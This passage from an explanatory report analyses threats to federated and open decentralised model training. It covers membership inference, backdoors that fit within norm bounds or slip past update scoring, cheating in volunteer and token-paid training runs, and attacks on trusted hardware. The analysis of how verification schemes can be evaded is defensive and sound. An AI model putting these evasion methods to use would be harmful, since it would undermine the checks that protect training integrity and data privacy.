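In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that even one such proof would use more resources than their entire protocol. Several later designs, including RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN, made checks on hidden updates more practical, but these checks still add work. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the group tests above, criticise EIFFeL for its high complexity.

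*Mario* (Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu) adapts ACORN's range proofs to a system with several servers and reports performance three to nine times better than ACORN's. Participants encrypt their updates so that only a set number of servers acting together can decrypt the sum. Each participant's overhead doesn't depend on the number of participants, whereas in ACORN it rises slowly as the federation grows.

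Having several servers also helps detect altered models, since they all hold the same model and an honest server can notice if another changes it. As long as fewer than half of the servers cheat, the honest ones can still deliver the correct result. Hospitals in a consortium could each run a server, but a keyboard company would have to find outside organisations that its users have reason to trust.

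A range proof limits an attacker's influence but does not remove it. Suppose the three hospitals limit every change to between −1 and +1. The first hospital can no longer report −28, but it can send +1 instead of its honest −1, which raises the new average from 3.5 to 3.7. It can do more damage by keeping the −1 and claiming 900 records instead of 100. The average change is then

(900 × −1 + 300 × 0 + 600 × 1) / 1,800 = −0.17

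and the new average falls to 2.83. The federation must therefore check the number of records too, or fix each member's influence in advance.

The proof also doesn't establish whether the records are real or what the update is for. An attacker can still plant a backdoor that fits within the bounds, as Wen and colleagues showed with an attack designed to survive norm bounding. The attacker can probably also continue active membership inference, because increasing the model's error on one record may take only a small change. None of the studies here measures how well range proofs prevent such inference.

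### Can trusted hardware keep a server honest?

Trusted hardware can check individual updates without showing them to the server's operator. It provides a sealed area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the computer's owner should not be able to read. The chip can also produce a signed statement that identifies the program running inside. Before sending anything, a phone can check this statement in three steps:

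1. It verifies that a genuine chip signed the statement.
2. It compares the program's fingerprint with a list of approved programs whose source code outsiders can inspect.
3. It encrypts its data so that only an approved program can read it.

Google calls its version of this approach confidential federated computations. In March 2025 it announced that it had used the approach to find words missing from Gboard's vocabulary. The 2026 system of Daly, Xiao and colleagues extends it to training models.

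Moving the training into sealed hardware removes several of the attacks above. Phones no longer train the model, so the server cannot send them altered versions of it. The sealed program can add all the noise for differential privacy itself, so a user still gets full protection even if the other users are fake. It can also limit or compare individual contributions without revealing them. False data remains a problem because the hardware cannot verify that a person typed a word.

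Publishing the code helps only if competent outsiders read it and can confirm that it matches the program on the server. Every phone must also receive the same list of approved programs. Otherwise, the operator could approve a special program for one user and regain the power it had when it could send one user a special model. A public log of approvals makes this harder to hide, but the user still relies on Google's app to check the log and the chip's signature.

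Physical access is a more serious weakness, since the operator keeps the servers in its own buildings. In December 2024, researchers published BadRAM, an attack that used about $10 of equipment to make AMD processors certify a sealed area as intact after someone had tampered with it. AMD responded with firmware updates. In October 2025, a second team published TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to read memory traffic and extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. An operator with such a key could run a different program while certifying that it was running the published one.

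Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. Trusted hardware is therefore better at stopping a remote intruder or a few dishonest engineers than a company willing to tamper with its own machines.

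## What happens when anyone may join?

Most of the attackers described so far acted only in experiments. Projects that accept strangers over the internet provide evidence about real ones. The earliest of these borrowed volunteers' spare computing power for work other than training models. Like a federation's server, their operators had to rely on results from machines they did not control.

### Cheating for a place on a leader board

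SETI@home, launched in May 1999, used volunteers' computers to search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Anyone could install its program, which fetched a piece of data, analysed it and returned the result. According to *SETI@home* (2025), the operators' own account, the project peaked at about one million active participants. It ran leaderboards of the volunteers who contributed the most computing power, and some people bought powerful computers to climb them.

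Others hacked the program to get credit for work they had not done. *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (Biersdorfer, 2001) reported that fewer than 1 per cent of work units showed signs of tampering, yet in some months the project used half its resources to catch cheats. The operators could easily close a cheat's account, but the cheat could open another. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) cites the project's director as saying that roughly 1 per cent of users cheated. At the project's peak, that would have been about 10,000 people.

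Some volunteers changed the program for other reasons. *The SETI@Home Protocol*, a set of seminar notes from 2000, describes modified versions that ran faster but less accurately. The operators asked the developers of these versions to stop distributing them. The project later let volunteers run their own versions and adopted many of them officially. It could do so because it checked the results, whatever software had produced them.

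### Doing the same work twice

To check results, the server sent each job to two computers and accepted the result if their answers matched. If not, it sent the job to a third computer, and so on until enough answers matched. Computers round numbers differently even when nobody is cheating, so the server allowed small discrepancies, such as 0.1 Hz in a signal's frequency or 1 per cent in its power.

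Running every job twice halved the project's effective computing power, so the operators began to exempt computers that had returned several correct results in a row, while still testing them at random. This reduced the duplicated work to a few per cent, but it also let a patient cheat earn the exemption with correct results and then submit false ones. If the server rechecks 5 per cent of a trusted computer's jobs, the probability that 20 false results all escape detection is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent.

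Repetition also fails if one person controls both computers. Einstein@Home, a similar project that searches for pulsars, accepts matching results only from computers with different owners, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). Someone with several accounts can get around this. If the server assigns jobs at random, an attacker with a share q of the accounts receives both copies of about q² of the jobs. Out of a million jobs, an attacker with 0.1 per cent of the accounts would control about one result, and an attacker with 1 per cent would control about 100.

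Cheaters may not need to coordinate. *BOINC* (2019), which describes the software behind many volunteer projects, gives the example of testing whether numbers are prime. The answer is usually the same, so two strangers who skip the work and return the usual answer will agree. The remedy is to require extra output that depends on the intermediate steps of the calculation.

Two Stanford students proposed hiding "ringers", items that a computer would find only by doing the work. David Anderson, SETI@home's coordinator, told Biersdorfer that this could show that a computer had done its work but not that its answer was correct. Ringers can therefore catch someone who claims credit without doing the work, but not someone who does the work and then falsifies the result.

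### Recomputing a training step

Cheating can do more harm in model training, where each step starts from the result of the one before. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a defence for groups that train on public data without a trusted server. They assume that fewer than half of the participants are hostile. The attackers may collude and know almost everything, except the honest participants' private keys and the secrets used to draw random numbers. Each training step works as follows:

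1. A public random number determines which records each participant uses. The participant calculates its update and publishes a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that commits the participant to that update.
2. The participants combine the updates with a robust rule that limits the influence of any update far from the centre.
3. They jointly draw random numbers that nobody can predict. These select some participants as validators and others for them to check.
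4. Each validator repeats the calculation of the participant it is checking.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation. They ban the participant if the accusation is true and the validator if it is false.

Suppose there are 16 participants, seven of them hostile, and one validator checks one other participant per step. If the draw is even, the probability that an honest validator checks a particular attacker is

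1/16 × 9/15 = 3.75%

An attacker can therefore expect to send about 27 false updates before it is banned, whether it attacks in every step or only occasionally. Against defences that look only for unusual updates, it could send more on average by spreading the attack over a longer run.

In an experiment with these numbers, the attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With a strict limit on unusual updates, one validator was enough to protect the model against every attack but one. When the attackers colluded to keep their updates within the normal range, the group needed two validators, or an eighth of its computing power.

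Gorbunov and colleagues propose a heuristic in which newcomers must compute honest updates over many consecutive steps before the group uses their work. An attacker's influence then depends on its computing power, not on how many identities it uses. Gorbunov and colleagues give formal guarantees for a fixed group but not for this heuristic.

Recomputation can detect false data, which code audits, phone checks and range proofs cannot do. One of the simulated attacks used reversed labels, and validators could detect it because they had the correct records. Hospitals could not use this method without showing one another their patients' records.

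Differences in hardware are another obstacle. A hash changes completely if one digit of the update changes, so honest participants must reproduce one another's calculations exactly. Gensyn's *Verde* points out that machine-learning programs often give different results on different hardware. Its system finds the first operation on which two parties disagree, so a referee can settle the dispute without repeating the whole task. SETI@home's solution of allowing small discrepancies is riskier in training, where small changes in the same direction add up.

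### Paying strangers for better updates

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital tokens. The run trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, and anyone could register without approval or identification. A scoring system called Gauntlet selected whose updates to use and set each participant's payment.

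Gauntlet does not recompute updates. A validator measures how much an update improves the model on a sample of public text:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − β × Δ)

Here L is the model's error, θ is the current model, Δ is the participant's update and β sets the size of the trial step. If the error falls from 2.50 to 2.48, the score is 0.02. The validator tests only five participants per round, so it keeps a running ranking, similar to chess ratings. The 15 highest-ranked participants then have equal influence on the model.

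This score alone would reward copying. Participants post their updates publicly, so a cheat could submit someone else's good update as its own, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own portion of the text. An honest update should improve the model more on that portion than on randomly chosen text. A copied update was trained on someone else's portion, so it should have no such advantage on the copier's, and the copier's score falls towards zero over time.

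Participants also lose part of their score if an update arrives late, has the wrong format or comes from an outdated model. Each failure multiplies one component of the score by 0.75, so five in a row reduce that component to 24 per cent of its original value. A participant that cheats therefore risks its future payments and its place among the 15.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining dangers. The score may not detect a malicious participant, and a single enormous update could ruin the model before the validator lowers its sender's rank. To reduce the second danger, they scale all updates to the same size. They report that this greatly reduced the impact of participants who broke the protocol, whether deliberately or by mistake, but they do not count these participants.

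### Covenant-72B

The same project later trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), mostly from the public web. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and Gauntlet accepted 16.9.

Gauntlet left out an average of 7.5 updates per round, and not only because of suspected cheating. It accepted at most 20 per round, and the operators deliberately kept spare participants to replace any that dropped out. It also rejected updates that seemed poor or dishonest, including suspected copies. The report does not count these cases separately, so it confirms that the operators had to filter out suspected cheating but not how common cheating was.

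Anyone could join, but the operators expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. These are far harder to obtain than an email address, although the operators did not check identity. The run was also small, with about 17 updates per round, so each update had roughly 6 per cent of the influence, as much as a member of a small consortium would have.

The number of people behind the updates is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues counted registered identities and treat 70 as a minimum, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner could also register several identities, so the true number could be lower.

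### When the score becomes the target

Gauntlet squares the scores before dividing the payments, to discourage participants from splitting their equipment among several identities. Suppose one identity with ten processors scores 10 points above the lowest score in the network, and ten identities with one processor apiece score 1 point above it. The single identity gets a weight of 10² = 100 and the ten small ones together get 10 × 1² = 10, so splitting costs nine tenths of the payment.

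This works only if scores rise quickly enough with computing power. If ten times the power only tripled the score, the single identity would get a weight of 9 and the ten small ones would still get 10 in total, so splitting would give slightly more weight. In a simulation, a participant that used twice as much text earned a higher rating, but this does not show how much the rating would rise with ten times the equipment.

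Other payment rules create different incentives. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes another training project on Bittensor that replaced a winner-takes-all reward with payments proportional to each participant's work. Under an exactly proportional rule, a participant who splits the same work across several identities earns the same total.

Scoring can also encourage participants to depart from the instructions in useful ways. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, participants were free to change the standard training program they received. In the first half of the run, the model improved faster than a centrally trained comparison model. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants processed more text than the program required or adjusted their settings to get an immediate improvement. But by the end, the two models had similar results on three standard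 tests, possibly because some participants had improved their scores at the time without improving the final model.

Rewards may also depend on something other than a participant's work. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of payments across the network's active projects. It found that stake, the amount of tokens committed to a participant, strongly predicted earnings, while performance was only weakly rewarded. This finding covers the whole network, not Gauntlet specifically, but if it held for a training run, acquiring tokens could be a better way to earn money than improving the model.

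### Deposits and spot checks

The company Prime Intellect opened only part of the training of INTELLECT-2, its 32-billion-parameter model, to strangers. Outside contributors, who could use consumer graphics cards, ran the model to generate answers to mathematics and programming problems. The company's own trusted computers then trained the model on those answers, and contributors never sent updates to it (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*).

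The designers anticipated several ways to get paid for less work:

- A contributor might cut answers short, because longer answers cost more to generate. Validators therefore check that an answer either reaches the maximum length or ends where the model had at least a 10 per cent probability of ending it.
- It might use a smaller, cheaper model. Each contributor must commit to a compact record of the model's internal calculations, which a trusted validator can check up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated the answer.
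- It might choose easy problems or reuse old ones. A fixed formula based on the contributor's address and the training step selects the problems, so the validator can repeat the selection.

These checks tolerate ordinary differences between graphics cards. Validators can inspect only a random sample of the files because contributors do not know which files validators will choose. If a file fails, the system evicts the contributor and "slashes" it, taking some or all of its staked tokens. If validators check one file in ten, the earlier reasoning about covert attackers implies that the stake deters cheating only if it is worth more than nine times the gain from one false file.

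A stake gives an anonymous contributor something to lose, much as a contract does for a known company. But the contributor can lose only the sum deposited, whereas a court could order a company to pay for further damage. A stake also does not stop an expelled contributor from returning under a new name with a new deposit.

Psyche, a training network from Nous Research, has not always been open to everyone, although that is its stated aim. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a network that anyone can join, coordinated by a blockchain. But the company's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* says it would screen contributors centrally during the test phase and open the network over time. Lidin and colleagues also list Psyche's 40-billion-parameter Consilience run as limited to approved participants.

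LambdaClass's *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* says contributors can join or leave between blocks of training steps. Some act as witnesses and use Bloom filters to verify the results they receive. A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items have arrived, so it can help confirm that an update was delivered but cannot show that the contributor calculated it honestly. According to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the Consilience run showed that large-scale training over ordinary internet connections was possible. The company chose the participants, so the run is weak evidence about how strangers behave.

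### Reward, sabotage and theft

People who cheat in open systems may want to collect a reward they have not earned, damage the project, or obtain information they should not have. Most misbehaviour that operators describe fits the first motive. The SETI@home cheats wanted credit, and participants who copy an update in Gauntlet receive tokens. According to the seminar notes on SETI@home, abolishing the rankings would remove the motive to cheat for credit but would not stop someone who wanted to forge or hide data.

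The defences also work differently against each motive:

| Defence | Unearned reward | Sabotage | Theft of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the work | Works unless the people doing it collude | Works unless the people doing it collude | Shows the data to more people |
| Scoring an update's effect | Catches idle and copying participants | Catches general damage but may miss a backdoor | No protection |
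| Taking a stake | Deters if the expected loss exceeds the gain | Makes an attack more expensive | No protection against someone who only watches |

Gauntlet's score could miss a backdoor because it measures the model's error on ordinary text. An attacker could do its assigned training honestly, add a small change that takes effect only when a rare trigger appears, and receive full payment. The reports on these open runs describe no such attack.

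One of the main reasons to expect honesty in a small consortium is weaker when contributors are paid. MELLODDY's drug companies joined to get a better model, so each had a reason not to spoil it. Anyone can use Covenant-72B, so people did not need to contribute to benefit. Payment in tokens gave them a reason to take part, but also to fake the work. A contributor who sells the tokens immediately loses nothing if the model turns out badly. One who keeps them might lose money if a failed run lowers their price, which may deter some cheating.

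Payment can also set contributors against one another. Gauntlet divides a fixed reward according to relative scores, so each participant earns more when the others do worse. INTELLECT-2 hid contributors' internet addresses from one another, partly to prevent them from knocking each other offline.

It is unclear how much payment increases cheating. Armin Lenz, a former executive at a commercial computing project, told Biersdorfer that any incentive, whether "stats, money or giveaways", would invite it. SETI@home partly supports him, since a ranking was enough to prompt cheating there. But SETI@home did not pay participants, so its estimate of about 1 per cent cheats does not show the effect of payment, and Lidin and colleagues give no comparable figure for their paid runs. The SETI@home figure also does not show whether the share of cheats rose as the project grew, because the project was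 open to everyone from the start.

These projects offer much less evidence about spying, because their contributors had few secrets to steal. SETI@home's volunteers analysed telescope recordings, and the language models learned mainly from public text and problems. The projects' defences often depend on this lack of secrecy. Gorbunov and colleagues' validators need the training data, and Gauntlet's participants can read every individual update. If the data were medical records, any stranger who joined could try the attacks described earlier on each hospital's update, because there would be no secure aggregation to hide it.

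*BOINC* suggests that sealed hardware could let volunteers' computers process sensitive data, such as patient records or commercial drug research. But each volunteer would have physical access to the computer holding someone else's secrets, and such hardware is weak against physical access, as described earlier.

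## How should a risk assessment change as the federation does?

No federation can defend against every attacker, so operators must decide which ones to plan for. A risk assessment records that decision and the reasons for it. Many entries in an assessment written for ten drug companies would be wrong for sixty, and more would be wrong for a project that strangers can join. Some entries can become wrong even if the number of participants stays the same.

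### From assets to controls

Pejó and colleagues, who analysed MELLODDY's risks, worked in five steps:

1. List the assets, meaning the things worth protecting, and the risk sources.
2. Note the controls already in place, such as secure aggregation.
3. State the risks, meaning what each risk source might achieve.
4. Find the threats, meaning the actions that could bring each risk about.
5. Add controls against the threats.

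Analysts repeat these steps until every remaining risk is acceptable, although the published analysis covers only one round. MELLODDY's assets included the compounds' fingerprints, the biological targets the companies tested them on, the test results and the models. The analysts gave each risk a severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (maximum) and each threat a feasibility from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (immediate). Inferring that somebody had used a certain compound got a severity of 4, as did inferring an unpublished target. Reconstructing the trunk, which only the server would need to do, got a 3. The analysts scored threats only for the risk of inferring that somebody had used a compound.

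The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the likelihood that someone attempts an attack from the likelihood that the attempt does harm. The likelihood of an attempt depends on the attacker's capability (its skill and resources), intent (what it wants) and targeting (how specifically it has chosen this organisation). A drug company in MELLODDY had the skill to spy on its nine rivals in the federation and knew who they were. A ransomware gang may be just as skilled, but it attacks whoever has weak security and may have no interest in the model.

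A likelihood also needs a time frame. If the chance of an attempt is 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18 per cent. An assessment for a one-year project therefore understates the risk if the project continues.

An assessor can begin with assets, attackers or weaknesses, and NIST warns that each starting point can lead the assessor to miss some risks. For example, an assessor who begins with a list of secrets will probably think of spies before saboteurs. A second assessment from another starting point can reveal what the first missed.

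### Recent guidance on federated learning

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote the short guide *Federated Learning* (2025) with Spain's data protection agency. The guide warns operators not to assume that updates are anonymous. An operator has to assess whether personal data is revealed by the final model, as in ordinary machine learning, and also by the models or updates that participants send during training. The answer depends on the system, so the guide recommends deciding case by case, at the start of the project.

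The guide also covers sabotage, noting that attackers can choose the weakest participant and that phones are hard to protect because their owners lack an organisation's expertise and resources. Its advice on false data is too optimistic. It states that operators can usually limit the damage by looking for unusual updates, but many of the attacks described earlier produce updates within the normal range. It also recommends secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates the server would need to inspect. An assessor should not assume both controls are fully effective unless the federation can check hidden updates.

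The guide does not represent the EDPS's official policy. Its advice to assess the risk at the start covers only the first assessment, and NIST says every assessment has a limited useful life because systems and threats change. Assessors should record their assumptions about attackers, weaknesses and harm so that someone can later check whether those assumptions still hold. NIST's *Genomic Data Threat Modeling* applies the same approach to genetic data, with analysts documenting the system, identifying threats, trying out safeguards and repeating the process as needed.

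### One score for two ways of finding the owner

For the risk that somebody infers the use of a compound, Pejó and colleagues scored three threats:

| Threat | Feasibility (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Recognising a compound from the finished trunk | 2 |
| Recognising a compound from one round's combined update | 4 |
| Combining membership inference with traffic data to find the compound's owner | 1 |

Traffic data means the timing and size of messages. In MELLODDY, all the companies sent messages of the same size in every round, so this data could not be used to distinguish one company from another. The score of 1 is reasonable for that method.

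But the analysts also found the method described earlier, in which an attacker compares results from before and after a company leaves. They concluded that finding the owner this way was at least as feasible as membership inference, which would justify a score of about 4. They gave both methods the same label, so someone reading only the score table would think attribution was very difficult. A clearer assessment would score them separately, with 1 for traffic data and 4 for comparing results if membership can change.

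Each score also needs to specify the attacker. The table of threats lists the server as the risk source for the first two attacks, but the analysts' explanation applies those scores to attacks by a participating company. They considered both attacks much harder for the server, because the companies used an extra mask to hide the combined update from it. If a later version dropped that mask to save effort, the server's scores would rise and the companies' would stay the same.

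### What is wrong with 0.93?

Pejó and colleagues combined the two membership attacks into one likelihood. They took the attacks' accuracies, 0.82 and about 0.6, as probabilities of success and calculated the chance that at least one succeeds:

1 − (1 − 0.82) × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.93

The calculation assumes that the two attacks are independent, as a footnote states. A larger problem is that guessing already has an accuracy of 0.5, so the same formula would give two coin tosses a likelihood of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though they reveal nothing.

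Accuracy also combines two different things, recognising compounds that were in the training data and clearing those that were not. The published results make it possible to separate them. The table does so for equal numbers of used and unused compounds, and assumes that the two tests make errors independently:

| Test | Used compounds flagged | Unused compounds flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
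| Combined update alone | 100% | 35% | 82% |
| Finished trunk alone | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Either test flags the compound | 100% | 63% | 68% |
| Both tests flag the compound | 68% | 15% | 76% |

An attacker who accepted a result from either test would be right 68 per cent of the time, less often than with the better test alone. An attacker who required both tests to agree would miss a third of the used compounds but have far fewer false alarms. This comparison is rough, because one test checks whether a compound was in a single round's data and the other checks whether it was in the training data at all.

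The figure of 0.93 also leaves out the chance that anyone attempts an attack. Pejó and colleagues acknowledge that motivation affects likelihood, but they calculate likelihood from feasibility alone to keep the demonstration simple. This amounts to assuming that anyone who can do harm will try to, which NIST allows if the assessor states the assumption. If the chance of an attempt were 10 per cent a year, the yearly likelihood of a successful attack could not exceed 10 per cent.

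One attack with a feasibility of 4 and a severity of 4 was enough reason for the analysts to add controls, regardless of the 0.93. After testing controls, they lowered the feasibility of both membership attacks to "very difficult". That score applies to the attacks they tested, and a new attack could raise it again.

They also rated compressing updates as having a mild effect on the model's accuracy. That rating holds for setting small changes to zero, which improved the model. But sending only the largest changes, or a random selection of changes, cut accuracy from 71 per cent to between 53 and 56 per cent. Assessors should therefore score the exact control the federation will use.

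### Scoring four versions of the federation

The following example is an illustration, and its scores are judgements, not measurements. It imagines four federations that train in MELLODDY's way, with secure aggregation and an honest server:

- Ten fixed members: the same ten companies take part in every round.
- Ten members with turnover: one company leaves each year and another replaces it.
- Sixty members with customers: companies still join by agreement and sometimes leave. They sell the model to outside customers and share the income.
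- Sixty open places: anyone may register under any name, and participants share the income.

In each cell, the first number is the likelihood of an attempt within a year and the second is the likelihood that an attempt succeeds, both scored from 1 to 5. An attack needs both, so the overall score after the arrow is the lower of the two, which is one of the rules NIST suggests. The number after each risk is its severity, from 1 to 4.

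| Risk | Ten fixed | Ten with turnover | Sixty with customers | Sixty open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that someone used a compound (4) | 3, 4 → 3 | 3, 4 → 3 | 4, 3 → 3 | 5, 3 → 3 |
| Learning which company used it (4) | 3, 1 → 1 | 3, 4 → 3 | 4, 3 → 3 | 5, 3 → 3 |
| Sabotage or a backdoor (3) | 1, 4 → 1 | 2, 4 → 2 | 3, 3 → 3 | 4, 4 → 4 |
| Taking a reward without contributing (2) | 2, 4 → 2 | 2, 4 → 2 | 4, 4 → 4 | 5, 4 → 4 |

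Turnover raises the second risk from 1 to 3 although the federation still has ten members. It also makes sabotage slightly more likely, since a company that is about to leave has less to lose if the others catch it.

When the federation grows to sixty members, each combined update mixes six times as many compounds, so a membership test gives more false alarms, but more people have a reason to try one. The overall score for learning that someone used a compound stays at 3. Sabotage becomes harder if the server limits the size of updates, but attempts become more likely because there are more members to hijack and more customers to harm. Shared income gives members a reason to pretend to contribute.

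Open admission raises the likelihood of attempts most. It also makes sabotage easier, because an attacker can register many times.

The overall scores also depend on the rule used to combine the two numbers, so two assessments are comparable only if they use the same rule. If the overall score were the higher one, the first row would be 4, 4, 4 and 5 instead of 3 throughout.

The example keeps severity constant, but severity could change too. Learning that one of nine rivals used a compound is more useful than learning that one of 59 did, so growth might lower the severity of that leak from 4 to 3. The severity of a backdoor might rise from 3 to 4 once customers rely on the model.

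Each federation also needs different additions to its lists of risk sources and controls:

| Federation | Risk sources to add | Motives to add | Controls to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed | Intruders in a member's systems | Ransom, harm to the project | Pause when a member is missing; certificates that the operator can revoke |
| Ten with turnover | Former and incoming members | Interest in a departing rival's compounds | Let members join and leave in groups |
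| Sixty with customers | Customers, members with weaker security | Income, harm to a customer | Limit each update; test each release for leaks |
| Sixty open | Anyone, under any number of names | Easy rewards, sabotage at little personal risk | Require proof of identity or a deposit; keep confidential records out |

Letting members leave only between training runs would not solve the attribution problem, because an attacker could compare one year's run with the next. Having members join or leave in groups helps more. If three companies leave together, the attacker learns only that at least one of them used the compound. Customers who buy successive versions of the model could make a weaker form of this comparison by running the test on each finished trunk.

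### Planning for an attacker nobody has met

The scores for attempts are the least certain part of the example. *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), an article from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, says it is often very difficult to tell whether real attackers will be curious, malicious or something in between, and that a wrong assumption may leave a system poorly defended.

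The cautious response is to assume the worst. NIST describes a range of approaches, from treating an attack as certain to happen eventually to treating anything that has not yet happened as unlikely. Assuming the worst avoids unpleasant surprises, but the resulting defenses can do harm. Strong noise can make a model useless, and robust aggregation can discard honest updates from members with unusual data. If a hospital federation makes its model useless to stop an attack that was never likely, it harms the patients the model could have helped.

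A simple calculation compares the two kinds of error. If a control costs C a year and prevents a share r of a loss L, it pays for itself when the yearly probability of the attack, p, satisfies

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a control costs €200,000 a year and would prevent 80 per cent of a €5 million loss. It is worthwhile if p, the annual probability of the loss, is above 5 per cent. If the assessors can say only that p is between 1 and 10 per cent, they can't tell whether the control is worthwhile. They could look for better evidence or a cheaper control, or buy the control anyway if they could not survive the loss.

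### Stating how many parties may be dishonest

An operator can also state how many dishonest parties the system should withstand, without predicting who they will be. TRUMPET, the platform behind the prostate cancer project FLUTE, does this by assuming that at least 80 per cent of the parties are honest.

FLUTE adds a version that counts data instead of parties. Suppose an intruder takes over one of ten hospitals, and that hospital holds 30 per cent of the records. The honest hospitals are still 90 per cent of the federation, but they hold only 70 per cent of the data. If the server weights updates by the number of records, the share of data is a better guide to the damage than the share of hospitals.

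The FLUTE project also expands the list of risk sources. Some of its participants are data hubs, which collect records from several hospitals. A hub may be honest while one of the hospitals supplying it colludes with an outsider. Where the system uses sealed hardware, the chip's manufacturer is also a possible attacker. FLUTE suggests combining chips from several manufacturers so that the protection fails only if all of them are malicious.

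An honest-fraction assumption is easy to check against a design, but someone still has to judge whether it is true. Suppose each party independently has a 5 per cent chance of becoming dishonest or being compromised by an intruder. With ten parties, the chance that more than a fifth are dishonest or compromised is 1.2 per cent. With sixty, it is less than one in 100,000, so in this example growth makes the assumption more likely to hold.

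That advantage disappears if a shared supplier could expose all the parties at once. In an open federation with 60 honest participants, an attacker needs only 16 fake identities to make up more than a fifth of the total. If registration takes only an email address, there is little basis for assuming that at least 80 per cent of participants are honest.

### What a red team can test

Red-team testing replaces some of this guesswork by asking people to attack the system. In 2025, NIST invited the public to attack federated models trained on soybean and dog genes, which avoided exposing human data. Gustavo de Carvalho Bertoli's attack scored highest overall in the membership inference part. Bertoli's paper, *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), describes the assumed attacker as a malicious server that could query each participant's own model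 and had help from one of the four participants.

De Carvalho Bertoli trained seven simple attacks on imperfectly labelled data, then used a colluding participant's known records to train an eighth program to decide how much weight to give each attack. An assessor who ruled out collusion would have missed this method.

NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) reports that the best membership attack was right 80 per cent of the time against the most vulnerable participant's model. The organisers tested models with no added noise and with differential privacy at ε values of 200 and 10. The models differed greatly in usefulness but resisted the best attacks about equally well. While preparing the test, the organisers found that increasing the noise ruined the models before it stopped membership inference. The participants had few records, some only about 50, and each record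 had thousands of values, which makes it hard to hide one record without losing what the model needs to learn.

Reconstructing the genes that identify an individual was much harder, with less than 10 per cent accuracy in the first test. The organisers later gave a second reconstruction problem separately to Anthropic's AI model Claude and to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Both took better account of how the data was encoded, and achieved up to 40 per cent accuracy. The second problem used different data, so the comparison is not exact, but it still shows why a red team's failure is weak evidence that an attack is impossible.

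Another entrant built a highly successful attack with the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Current models are far more capable, so an assessment that gives unskilled attackers a low capability score may already be out of date.

The exercise tested only the attacker that its organisers specified. It did not cover sabotage, participants who join and leave, or secure aggregation that hides individual models. Mat Weldon of Britain's Office for National Statistics told the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit that designing a new federated system is easier than red-teaming it, because most systems are custom-built and each has many parts that need separate tests.

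These approaches work best together. An operator can state a tolerated fraction, use a red team to test whether the system withstands it, and plan for the worst case where a single successful attack would cause unacceptable harm.

### MELLODDY's audits and votes

MELLODDY checked its platform's security before each yearly run. The process took about five weeks, according to Dieckmann and Göller's *IT security of the MELLODDY platform*. An outside company, cirosec, spent two weeks examining the design, reading the code and trying to break in. The project then had two weeks to fix problems, and retesting took another week. The drug companies decided which problems needed fixing, since their data was at stake.

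Each company then consulted its own security staff and voted on whether to take part in the run. At least six of the ten had to vote in favour. In the first two years, the project got all ten companies' security teams to agree.

The vote regularly let the companies reconsider the risk, but six companies could approve a run that four considered unsafe. If the four then stayed out, the change in membership could help an attacker find out who owned a compound. A federation with such a rule should decide in advance what happens to companies that vote no.

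In both years, the project also found faults after the audit and had to change the code quickly. Experts from the drug companies reviewed each change, and a minimum number had to approve it. Dieckmann and Göller, who both worked at Bayer, consider this acceptable for small, understandable changes. The procedure is weaker than an outside audit because the reviewers worked for companies that the risk analysis treats as possible attackers. Requiring approval from several rivals reduces that danger, though they could all miss the same fault.

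Dieckmann and Göller also mention that an attacker might poison the models, a possibility the published risk analysis left out. Two teams in one project can therefore work from different attacker models, and a shared record of their assumptions would show the difference.

### When to reassess

A yearly review suits a project with one run a year and fixed members. Other federations need to respond to events as well. NIST lists general reasons to reassess, including security incidents and changes to software, controls or threats. For a federation, the evidence in the earlier sections suggests more specific ones:

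| Event | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| A member joins, leaves or misses rounds | Whether an attacker can find out who owns a record |
| Two members merge | Collusion, and the number of independent parties |
| The operator relaxes admission | Fake identities, and whether contracts still deter |
| The federation sells the model or pays participants | New risk sources and motives |
| Training continues beyond the planned number of rounds | Total privacy loss, and slow poisoning |
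| Members begin to take several local training steps | Whether an attacker can sort records by owner |
| The operator announces the last run | Whether the threat of expulsion still deters |
| A shared program, supplier or chip proves faulty | The chance that many members fail together |
| Researchers publish a stronger attack, or AI tools make one easier | Attackers' capability |

A small change can matter if it crosses a threshold. An attacker model that assumes at least 80 per cent of parties are honest allows for two dishonest parties out of ten. If one honest party leaves, two dishonest parties would make up 22 per cent of the remaining nine, so the model allows for only one.

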